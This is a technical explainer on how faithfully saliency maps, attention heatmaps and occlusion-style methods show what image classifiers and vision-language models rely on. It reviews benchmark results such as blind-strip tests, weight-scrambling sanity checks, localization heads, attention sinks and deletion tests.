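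On the modified ResNet, the less faithful method, Grad-CAM, nevertheless fitted the outlined objects slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin then showed 42 crowd workers the two methods' maps side by side for 250 combinations of picture and class, without saying which was which. Five workers compared each pair of maps on size, smoothness and focus on the object, giving 3,750 answers. They more often judged the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder for all twenty classes, bigger for sixteen, and more focused on the object for eighteen. For sofas, workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

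Nobody had told the workers what the network used, so they could judge only how the maps looked. Their answers therefore don't measure faithfulness, but they do suggest that a reviewer would find the map with the known error more convincing in this case.

### A classifier with a blind strip

Comparing a map with the true contributions requires calculating those contributions. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested maps another way. They built a network with several fully connected layers in which part of the image could not affect the output.

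1. They started from VGG16 and removed its last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 positions.
2. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set to zero every weight from the bottom nine rows of the grid. Only the top five rows could influence the answer.
3. They traced the connections back to the pixels. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, had no remaining route to the output.
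4. They trained the network on ImageNet. It named 66.5% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.
5. They made 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Half were composites of ImageNet photographs and half came from an image generator.

A faithful map should be blank over the lower animal. To score the maps, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared values in the blind strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. This score measures how strongly the maps marked the strip, not how many maps marked it. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49 out of 100.

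| Method | Composite photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM put most of its heat on regions the network could use, but it also marked an animal that had no effect on the answer. The cause is the same as in the two-position example. A fur detector gets its weight from the upper rows, where fur affects the answer, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to fur in the lower rows too. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients and instead weights each detector by masking the picture with the detector's responses, but it makes a similar error because it also uses one weight per detector for the whole grid.

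HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero. A zero score doesn't make it exact in the upper part of the picture, because the network has several fully connected layers.

The test partly creates the condition under which averaging fails, since an ordinary classifier has no blind strip. Networks without one probably vary less from one position to another, so the error may be smaller. But any network with separate weights for each position can have the problem to some degree, and its user has no blind strip to measure the error with.

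Rao, Böhle and Schiele designed a similar test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They arranged four pictures in a square, passed each one through the feature detectors separately and gave each its own final classifier, so that no picture could affect another's score. Two opposite corners contained the same class. Some of the methods they tested marked both corners, although only one could have contributed to the score being explained.

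### Scrambling the classifier's weights

A simpler check needs no specially built network. If a map describes what a classifier has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned no real connection between pictures and labels, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

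Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. This method also traces the score back to the pixels, but it discards negative values on the way, which gives crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, failed too. Selvaraju and colleagues had recommended it for its fine detail, and in their own check of faithfulness its rank correlation of 0.261 was slightly better than Grad-CAM's.

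Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier. The two looked strikingly similar. In a photograph of a bird, the edges trace the bird, so a viewer who expects to see the bird will mistake them for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

Some methods neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the picture fades in from black. After scrambling, the bird was still visible in its maps, but so many values had switched between positive and negative that the correlation with the original map fell to almost zero. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure. On one measure of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

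The test is still useful for rejecting methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies brain tumours, at first scrambling only the final layer, which left the network unable to classify anything. The maps' rank correlation with the originals was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM, 0.330 for Grad-CAM and 0.265 for HiResCAM. Eigen-CAM's maps could not have changed, because the method ignores the class weights, like the principal component that Yasuki and Taki used. LayerCAM's result is more worrying, because its maps peaked inside the tumour on 30.7% of the scans, more often than those of any other earlier method in the comparison. Grad-CAM's did so on 19.9%. An auditor who chose among the earlier methods by that score would have picked one whose maps barely depend on how the network turns features into a diagnosis.

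Passing the test proves much less. If an exact map were flipped from left to right, it would still change whenever the weights change, so it would pass despite marking the wrong side of every picture. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the test and still marked the blind strip. The scores also don't rank the methods that pass. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scrambled more layers, the differences between most gradient-based methods were smaller than the variation between random draws. Adebayo and colleagues described their own tests as a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

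A method can also fail the weight test because of the pictures researchers choose. In a picture of a single object, a map made mostly of edges lands on that object whatever the weights are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, because it marked the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights.

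Scrambling weights also doesn't address why the classifier chose one class over another, which auditors often want to know. *CASE* (2025) reports that many of these methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes in the same picture. Sometimes that may be accurate, because a tree trunk can raise the scores for both "woodpecker" and "owl", but then the trunk doesn't explain why the classifier chose "woodpecker". The newer Finer-CAM instead looks for regions that separate a class from its closest alternatives, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

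### From feature cells to pixels

Even where the guarantee for HiResCAM holds, it covers only positions on the feature grid. Each cell in the grid has a receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect its value, which is much larger than the patch directly beneath the cell. Stretching the grid over the photograph treats each cell as if it described only that patch.

Its width can be worked out backwards from a single cell, with a formula given in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025). If a layer has filters $k$ positions wide that move $s$ positions at a time, a region $r$ cells wide in its output depends on a region of its input with the width

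$$r' = s \cdot r + (k - s)$$

In the network with the blind strip, a cell that colours a square of about 16 by 16 pixels in the heatmap can depend on 196 by 196 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. We can calculate the width of that region by working backward from the cell, starting at 1. Each layer with a filter 3 wide that moves one step adds 2 to the width, so three such layers turn 1 into 7. Each pooling step that merges pairs of positions doubles the width. After each group of layers, the width is 7, 14, 20, 40, 46, 92, 96, 192 and finally 196.

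This explains why Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to cut off nine of the fourteen rows of cells to put just 54 rows of pixels out of reach. It also shows a problem with HiResCAM's perfect score. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of each picture, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the answer. The classifier could use the pixels in the 37% between through cells higher up, but HiResCAM could never show this. A blank area in an exact feature map therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignored those pixels.

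The size of the full receptive field overstates the problem, because some pixels in it influence the cell more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a pixel near the centre can affect the cell through many paths in the network, while a pixel at the edge has very few. They prove for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve. In a network trained to label street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the part with noticeable influence was only about 150 pixels across, up from 100 before training.

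Stretching the grid over the picture is therefore a reasonable approximation for large objects. But 150 pixels is still more than nine times the width of the square that each of that network's cells would colour. The bell curve is also an average, so a distinctive mark far from the centre might have more influence in a particular picture than the curve implies. If a horse classifier's map is high over the horse's legs, the cells there may be responding partly to a source tag in the nearby corner.

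Coarse cells cause a second difficulty when the evidence is small. In the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the picture on average, which is less than one cell of the final 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour on only 1.3% of these scans. Adding a map from an earlier layer, with a 30 by 30 grid, raised the figure for their own method from 7.3% to 27.7%. However, HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't hold at earlier layers, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM becomes much worse at telling classes apart there.

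*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network that searches radio telescope data for signs of alien technology. The signals are lines one or two frequency channels wide, but each cell of the network's last grid covers 32 channels, so the paper used an earlier layer, where each cell covers 16. To check the maps, it added an artificial signal to a recording and subtracted the clean recording's map from the new one, which left only the change that the signal had caused. It also erased the region that Grad-CAM had marked to see whether the network's score dropped.

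## Reading locations from the attention of a vision-language model

A class activation map divides up a single class score, but a vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token every attention head computes a new set of weights on the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that many researchers use for this work, has 1,024 heads, so a 50-token description produces 51,200 small heatmaps. To get a usable pointer, someone has to choose which heatmaps to keep and how to combine them.

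Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, keep all of them. Their method, attend-and-segment, produces an outline for each thing that the model mentions:

1. Ask the model to describe a picture. As it generates each token, record the weights that every head in every layer puts on the visual tokens.
2. Average these weights over all layers and heads. This gives one map $A_i$ for each generated token $i$.
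3. Average the maps of all $r$ tokens in the answer and subtract the result from each map:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = A_i - \frac{1}{r} \sum_{j=1}^{r} A_j$$

4. Find the noun phrases in the answer with a standard language-processing program. For each phrase, average the maps of the tokens that form its main noun.
5. Enlarge this map to the size of the picture and find its highest point.
6. Give the point to SAM, the outlining model, which draws the outline of an object there.

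The subtraction corrects for patches that get a lot of attention regardless of the word. Suppose a model writes "cat and dog" about a picture with four patches, and the averaged attention weights, in thousandths, are as follows.

| Token | Cat | Dog | Wall | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| "and" | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| "dog" | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Mean of the three | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
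| "cat" minus the mean | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" minus the mean | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, the highest value for every word is on the wall. Afterwards, "cat" peaks on the cat and "dog" on the dog.

The subtraction also removes any other attention that stays constant from word to word. If a model attended equally strongly to a photographer's source tag for every word of its description, the tag would disappear from every map, even though an auditor would want to see it. The method works better for long answers than short ones, because a one-word answer leaves almost nothing to average over.

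### Who draws the outline

Cao and colleagues first tested the points without the outlines. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe photographs from MS-COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects, and matched its noun phrases to the kinds of object in each picture. The point of highest attention fell on an object of the right kind 34.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for random points. The attention carries information about location, but about two thirds of the points missed. They also left out phrases that matched nothing in the picture, so the test can't show what the attention maps look like when a model describes an object that isn't there.

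A second test used grounded conversation generation, in which a model describes a picture and outlines the things it mentions. The main score, mask recall, gives credit only if both the phrase and the outline are close enough to the reference. GLaMM, the strongest earlier model in the comparison, was trained on pictures with outlined objects.

| Model | Source of the outlines | Mask recall | Average IoU of outlines | Caption score |
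|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaMM | Its own trained mask output | 40.8 | 65.6 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention peak and SAM | 42.7 | 59.3 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Attention peak and SAM | 44.2 | 65.6 | 15.6 |
| DiffLMM | Attention peak and SAM | 44.2 | 62.1 | 18.2 |

All three models without trained mask outputs had higher recall than GLaMM. Better wording probably explains part of LLaVA-1.5's lead, because its captions were closer to the human-written ones than GLaMM's were, while its outlines fitted less well. But wording can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-NeXT's captions were no better than GLaMM's.

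SAM makes the outlines sharp. The vision-language model supplies only one point, and SAM can draw a clean outline around whatever lies there, even if the point is random. When Cao and colleagues gave SAM DiffLMM's whole attention map instead of its peak, mask recall on the validation pictures fell from 46.6 to 36.5. They explain that attention tends to settle on a few spots within an object instead of covering all of it. If a model's heads attend only to a horse's ear, the auditor may therefore see an outline of the whole horse, which isn't evidence that the model used the legs, the mane or even most of the head. The auditor has to look at the attention map to see what the model itself contributed.

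DiffLMM is Cao and colleagues' variant of LLaVA-1.5, with a second image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which is trained to match whole pictures to whole captions, and this training does little to make it record where things are. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures from text by removing noise, so it has to position each object in the picture. DiffLMM adds some noise to the picture, runs one denoising step of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and takes features from the middle of that computation. It combines these with CLIP's features and is trained on the same data as LLaVA-1.5. The share of points on the right kind of object rose from 34.0% to 40.2%, while accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.3%.

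The better maps describe DiffLMM, though, so they don't help somebody who is auditing LLaVA-1.5.

### Attention sinks

Real models also attend to patches like the wall patch in the example. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B put high attention on the same few irrelevant patches of a picture whether the word was "knife" or "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where full stops, line breaks and the marker that opens a text draw heavy attention despite carrying little meaning.

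Sinks have a recognisable signature. Inside the language model, each token is a long list of numbers, and in a sink token a few of these numbers are enormous. They sit at the same places in the list for every sink, and the underlying language model determines which places. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are numbers 1,415 and 2,533, which are also the ones that spike for the opening marker. Kang and colleagues measure the spike in a token $x$ with $n$ numbers as

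$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{m} x_m^2}}$$

where $D$ is the set of those places. They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20, which means that one of the numbers is at least 20 times the typical size. Among visual tokens with high attention, this measure separated the irrelevant ones clearly from the relevant ones.

Removing the sink tokens hardly affected the model's performance, despite all the attention they received. This can happen because a head multiplies each token's value by its weight, so a large weight on a small value has little effect. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.6 and a value of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a patch of the cup with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 2 contributes 0.2. The heatmap would make the sink look six times as important as the patch, even though it contributed less than a third as much.

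Attention sinks distort averaged maps especially, because the sinks stay in the same place while the useful signal is weak and differs from head to head. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that the patches relevant to an answer receive less attention than the average patch, even after ordinary fine-tuning.

Subtracting the mean map is the simplest remedy. In Cao and colleagues' test, it raised DiffLMM's mask recall on the validation pictures from 44.1 to 46.6, but the peaks were often usable without it. Another option is to find the sinks by their spikes and ignore them. Kang and colleagues go further and change the model while it runs. They pick out the heads that focus on the image and, within those heads, move attention from the sinks to the other visual tokens. This improved performance on a range of tasks without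 training. As with DiffLMM, though, the resulting maps describe the altered model.

Discarding sinks carries some risk too. Cao and colleagues mention an explanation from earlier work, that image encoders reuse uninformative background patches for internal calculations. If so, a token over a blank wall might hold information about the whole picture. The removal test suggests that such tokens matter little on the tasks Kang and colleagues tried, but they could still matter for a particular answer.

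### Three heads out of a thousand

A pointer can use only some of a model's attention heads. Cao and colleagues tried single heads and gave up on them because mask recall averaged only 18.4, and the best head reached 34.3. But they tested just 16 heads, every eighth head from every eighth layer. If only three of 1,024 heads were good at locating things, a sample of 16 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

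In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also studied sinks, searched all the heads except those in the first two layers. They gave models 1,000 pairs of pictures and phrases, such as "third from right", from RefCOCO, a collection of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph. They measured each head's attention from the last token of the phrase to each visual token, and applied two criteria.

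The first criterion is total attention to the image, measured by summing each head's attention weights over all the visual tokens and averaging this sum over the 1,000 pairs. Most heads scored low because they attended mainly to text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a head needed an average of at least 0.24 to pass.

The second is spatial concentration. They marked every patch whose weight was above the map's average and grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters. If cluster $C_i$ contains a share $P(C_i)$ of the marked patches, the map's spatial entropy is

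$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

A map with a single cluster has an entropy of 0, one with two equal clusters has 0.69, and one with four equal clusters has 1.39. For each pair, the researchers listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy. The localization heads are the ones that appeared most often in these lists.

Neither criterion requires the cluster to be on the object that the phrase describes, so a head that always attended to one sink patch would meet both. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the maps with outlines drawn by people. Heads that were selected more often had maps that overlapped more with the correct object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they examined.

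To locate an object in a new picture, the method smooths the attention maps of the top three heads, adds them together, keeps the patches above the average and draws a box around the largest cluster. The table shows how often this box reached an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Phrases average 8.4 words in RefCOCOg and 3.6 in RefCOCO.

| Model or method | Source of the box | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg |
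|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | Best earlier method without extra training | 65.0 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Three heads | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Three heads | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| Shikra-7B | Fine-tuned to give boxes | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Ferret-7B | Fine-tuned to give boxes | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| CogVLM-17B | Fine-tuned to give boxes | 92.8 | 89.8 |

Locations read from three attention heads of an ordinary model were nearly as accurate as those from models of the same size that had trained on bounding boxes. The method worked on all ten models that Kang and colleagues tried, although the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached only 73.2% on RefCOCO.

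The choice of heads matters a great deal. Selecting heads by only the first criterion lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's RefCOCO score from 87.2% to 23.9%, and using only the second lowered it to 31.3%. Choosing the best-looking heads separately for each picture gave 67.4%, because a compact cluster in one picture can arise by chance. On a related test with outlines, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 with three heads and 65.4 with five. The average over the ten models was also highest with three heads. That average was measured on validation pictures that people had outlined, so the method isn't entirely free of location labels.

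Sengar, Saurez and colleagues (2026), in *Few Contrastive Attention Heads Enable Visual Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models*, also conclude that a few heads, which they call contrastive, are enough. Intervening on heads points to a similarly small number. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports that about 1.7% to 2.6% of heads link phrases to regions, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* traces this linking to a very small set of heads that lies earlier in LLaVA than in InternVL.

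A model may fail to write down a location that can be read from its attention heads. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the coordinates of a box, it was right for 2.9% of the RefCOCOg phrases, compared with 82.3% for the boxes they read from its heads. Some of this gap may come from the format in which they asked for coordinates. They also think the LLaVA models' training data probably included box coordinates, so this may not be emergent grounding in the strict sense. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an auditor shouldn't take wrong coordinates in a model's text as proof that it can't locate something.

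Internal pointers can also show how a model goes wrong. Given a row of bananas and the phrase "third from right", LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to pick out the correct banana. One localization head's attention map was high on both the third and fourth bananas. This suggests that the model interpreted the phrase roughly correctly but couldn't determine the exact position. A single wrong bounding box wouldn't have shown this.

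An auditor also needs to know which token an attention map comes from. Attend-and-segment takes its maps from the words the model generates, so they at least correspond to parts of the answer. Kang and colleagues take their maps from the end of a phrase a person typed, before the model has generated anything. Their method can show where the model locates "the man's left hand", but not why the model then said the man was waving.

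### When grounding appears during training

Studies of finished models can't show when these heads acquire their role. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and examined them at many points during training.

Their main experiment used no pictures. They took transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening in the room, and gave every word two unrelated codes. "Book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different to the model as "book" and "train", so it had to learn the connection from the data. In the test, a note reported that the child had asked for a new book, and the child then said "I love this". The researchers measured how surprising the model found the spoken word "book" next, using

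$$s = -\log P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

They then replaced the book in the note with a toy or another object and measured again. The difference shows how much the model gains from having the right object in the scene. They repeated this for 100 words, each with ten contexts and 99 wrong objects.

Surprise fell steadily during training when the note contained the right object, but soon levelled off at a high value when it contained a wrong one. Early on, the gain was largest for words whose two codes often appeared close together in the transcripts, as expected if the model was only counting which codes occur together. This relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing, so counting can't fully explain the gain.

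Wu and colleagues also looked for heads that carry information from the object in the note to the place where the model predicts the spoken word. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight, which discounts attention that doesn't affect the prediction. They counted a head if at least 30% of its total came from this connection. On average, a test context activated 0.07 such heads after 500 training steps, 2.28 after 5,000 and 6.71 after 20,000. These heads were mostly in layers 7 and 8 of 12, and turning them off made the model worse at predicting the right word.

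With real pictures in place of the notes, the pattern was the same but the gain was smaller. After 20,000 steps, the model already had about 32 heads whose image signal came mainly from patches inside the box around the right object, and this number barely changed afterwards. Turning these heads off at that stage raised surprise to 9.96, while turning off the same number of random heads raised it to 9.95. After 300,000 steps, the figures were 8.96 and 8.11. The heads therefore pointed to the object well before the model's prediction depended on them more than on other heads. An auditor who inspected their maps at 20,000 steps would have found the maps plausible and overestimated the heads' importance.

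These models had 12 layers and far less training data than a commercial system, so their step counts don't show when a large model learns to locate things. Wu and colleagues did find many attention heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but this was a case study, and they did not test the effect of turning those heads off.

### What the scores compare

RefCOCO is easier than real use because each of its phrases describes exactly one object in the picture. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that real phrases often fit several objects or none. In *GroundingME*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether models score well on such collections by pattern-matching on simplified data. Models now score above 90% on the older collections, but the best model they tested located only 45.1% of the objects in 1,005 harder examples, and most models scored 0% when the described object was absent. Reading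 the attention also fails when the object is absent. An attention map nearly always has a highest point, so both attend-and-segment and the localization heads will mark a place for "the bicycle" in a picture without one.

Point accuracy, mask recall and box accuracy, like the location scores for class activation maps, measure agreement with labelled objects, not whether the model relied on those objects. Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier studies, including work by Cao and colleagues. They say these studies treat overlap between attention and objects as grounding, when the overlap is only a correlation.

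Suppose a vision-language model recognises horse photographs by their source tag, as the Fisher vector classifier did. An auditor types "the horse", and three localization heads mark the horse because the phrase describes it. RefCOCO would count a box around the horse as correct.

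## Testing whether an answer depends on the highlighted region

An auditor could test this model by covering the horse with a grey rectangle. If the model still answers "horse", the answer didn't depend on the pixels in the box, however well the box fits. A deletion test does this for many pictures and counts how often the answer changes.

Covering any part of a picture can change a model's answer. An auditor who covers the marked region and counts the changed answers therefore needs a matched control, which covers a region of the same size elsewhere. If covering the marked region changes 30% of the answers and covering a random region changes 28%, the pointer is hardly better than a region picked at random.

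*AnswerMap* (2026) reports a test of this kind on Qwen3-VL-4B. It used 400 questions from TextVQA, where the answer is usually a word or number visible in a photograph, and compared several kinds of heatmap:

1. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly with the full picture.
2. Reduce the heatmap to an 8 by 8 grid and pick its eight highest cells, which cover 12.5% of the picture.
3. Fill those cells with grey, ask the question again and record whether the answer changed.
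4. Do the same with eight cells chosen at random.

| Source of the covered region | Correct answers that changed | Gap over random, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap (yes/no questions about strips of the picture) | 53.4% | 45.2 |
| Occlusion (covers one cell at a time) | 48.8% | 40.6 |
| T-MM (combines attention with gradients) | 36.8% | 28.6 |
| TAM (matches visual tokens to the answer's words) | 33.2% | 25.0 |
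| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 10.6 |
| Attention rollout (multiplies attention through all layers) | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| Random region | 8.2% | 0 |

The gap is the part of the effect due to the grey cells' location. For AnswerMap it is 45.2 points, more than four times the gap for the best attention layer. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, greying AnswerMap's region changed 22.4% of answers, while greying a random region changed 4.5%. Greying the best attention layer's region changed only 3.0%, so an auditor would have done slightly better by picking cells at random.

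The size of the gap also depends on the control, because a random region sometimes covers the evidence by luck. If all the evidence is in one cell, eight random cells out of 64 will include it one time in eight. A second control therefore drew random cells only from outside every method's region, and greying them changed just 3.3% of the TextVQA answers. This control better measures the harm that grey cells do by themselves, but it is too easy a comparison for a pointer because it uses only parts of the picture that no method selected as important.

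In some models that have learned to find relevant regions, attention is a much better guide to what the answer depends on. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the regions that a trained visual grounder attended to, and accuracy on a visual search test fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

### How a deletion test can mislead

Models rarely see photographs with grey squares during training, so an answer may change because the picture looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. The matched control only partly corrects for this, since a grey square in the middle of a shop sign is probably more disruptive than one in the sky. Auditors can check for this effect by filling the cells differently. When the researchers blurred the cells instead of greying them, 54.0% of the TextVQA answers changed for AnswerMap's region and 8.7% for a random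 region, almost the same as with grey squares.

The choice of fill probably matters little here because neither grey nor blur leaves the letters readable. It can matter more for objects. If a test blacks out only a horse's pixels, the silhouette is still evidence of a horse, so the test can wrongly suggest that the model didn't use that region.

A second copy of the evidence has the same effect, as with the two speed limit signs. General knowledge can also have this effect. If someone asks what colour a stop sign is, the model can answer without using the picture, so covering the sign doesn't change the answer.

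But a model that could have answered without the picture may still have used it. The researchers removed the whole picture to find out which correct answers needed it. Covering AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the picture and 22.0% of those that didn't. Covering a random region changed 2.4% of the answers that didn't need it. In the 22.0% of cases, the model answered correctly with the full picture and with no picture, but changed its answer when only the marked region was covered, so it had probably been using the picture.

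The size of the mask also affects the result. Suppose that all the evidence is in one cell and a pointer always finds it. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the picture, covering the marked region changes every answer, and covering a random region changes a share $m$ of them. The largest possible gap is

$$1 - m$$

This is 87.5 points for a mask that covers 12.5% of the picture, but only 50 points for one that covers half. A mask that is too small, however, can make a perfect pointer appear to fail. If the evidence fills 16 cells, covering eight of them may leave enough for the model to answer.

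FPVG, a measure Reich and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes whole objects, so there is no region size to choose. However, somebody has to list the relevant objects for every question, and FPVG measures the model's reliance on those objects, not the quality of a particular heatmap.

### Asking about one strip at a time

Occlusion is the simplest way to make a heatmap from a model's answers. It greys out one cell of the picture, records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls, and repeats this for every cell. An 8 by 8 map takes 65 runs, one for the full picture and one for each cell. The method is almost a deletion test done cell by cell, so we might expect it to do well on deletion tests. Like those tests, it misses evidence that appears twice, because covering one of two identical signs has no effect.

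AnswerMap tests whether a part of the picture is sufficient instead of whether it is necessary. It cuts the picture into $K$ horizontal strips and $K$ vertical strips. The model sees one strip at a time, with nothing around it, and has to say whether the thing in the question is there. The method doesn't use the word that the model writes. It takes the model's scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the two possible answers and turns them into a probability:

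$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The value of each cell in the map is the product of the probabilities for the two strips that cross there:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose the two speed limit signs stand at the same height, on the left and right of the road. With two rows and three columns, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to every strip that contains a sign and 0.1 to the others. If the right sign is lower than the left one, both rows contain a sign, and the map changes:

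$$M_{\text{same height}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.09 & 0.81 \\ 0.09 & 0.01 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_{\text{different heights}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.09 & 0.81 \\ 0.81 & 0.09 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first map marks both signs, whereas occlusion would mark neither. The second map also marks two empty corners, because the method identifies which rows and which columns contain a sign but not which row goes with which column. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limitation.

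Wide strips give a coarse map, but the model can't recognise much in very thin ones, and with 40 strips in each direction most of the signal disappears. The researchers therefore also tried multiplying a map with three strips in each direction by one with five. The edges of the two grids fall in different places, so together they divide each side of the picture into seven parts. This takes 16 questions, the same number as the 8 by 8 map.

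AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the model's first token, so it also works on some closed models. The researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol through OpenAI's API, which doesn't give auditors access to attention weights or gradients.

Its advantage over occlusion on the deletion test is small. The difference was 4.6 points on Qwen3-VL-4B and less than one point on three other models. With 400 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. The advantage in speed is clearer. The 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs instead of 65, which reduced the time per map on Qwen3-VL-4B from 1.80 seconds to 0.41.

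### Agreement with the model's own pointing

*AnswerMap* also checks its maps against the places where the model points. The researchers gave the model phrases from RefCOCOg and asked it to write the coordinates of the object each phrase describes. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a heatmap is higher at the model's coordinates than in a randomly chosen cell. A map with no information scores 0.5.

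On the 4B model, AnswerMap scored 0.82 with eight strips in each direction and 0.85 with the combination of three and five. T-MM scored 0.66, occlusion 0.65 and the best attention layer 0.38. Attention did better on Qwen3-VL-8B, where it reached 0.63 and was the strongest of the alternatives, but well below AnswerMap's 0.82.

This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the deletion result. Qwen3-VL-4B's point fell inside the correct box for 94.5% of the phrases, so agreeing with that point was almost the same as finding the described object. A model that recognises horse photographs by their source tag might still point to the horse when asked, and answer "yes" for the strips that contain the animal. Its point and its answers would agree, but neither would show that it had used the tag.

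The method could expose some shortcuts. If the tag alone is enough to make the model report a horse, the model will also answer "yes" when shown a strip that contains only the tag. But the method would miss a cue that works only in combination with the rest of the picture.

The map also consists of the model's answers to new questions about strips, so it doesn't record how the model reached its original answer. *AnswerMap* argues that its method guarantees reliance on the image, because the model can't tell the strips apart using general knowledge about horses. The controls support this for the map. When the researchers ran the strips on a blank picture, the agreement score was exactly 0.5, and with a different photograph it was 0.475. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the original answer. The highest value in the map predicted whether an answer needed the picture no better than chance,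 with an AUC of 0.49.

An auditor can therefore use the strips to choose a region, but has to cover that region and repeat the original question to test whether the answer depended on it. A box drawn by a person could also pass this test.

### Claims about objects that aren't there

A heatmap normally has a highest point even when the object is missing, but in AnswerMap the height of that point helps show whether the model recognised the object. If the model doesn't recognise a bicycle in any strip, every probability is low, so the values across the whole map are low.

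The test used POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and the object was absent in 223 of these cases. The map's maximum value separated the correct "yes" answers from the incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.83.

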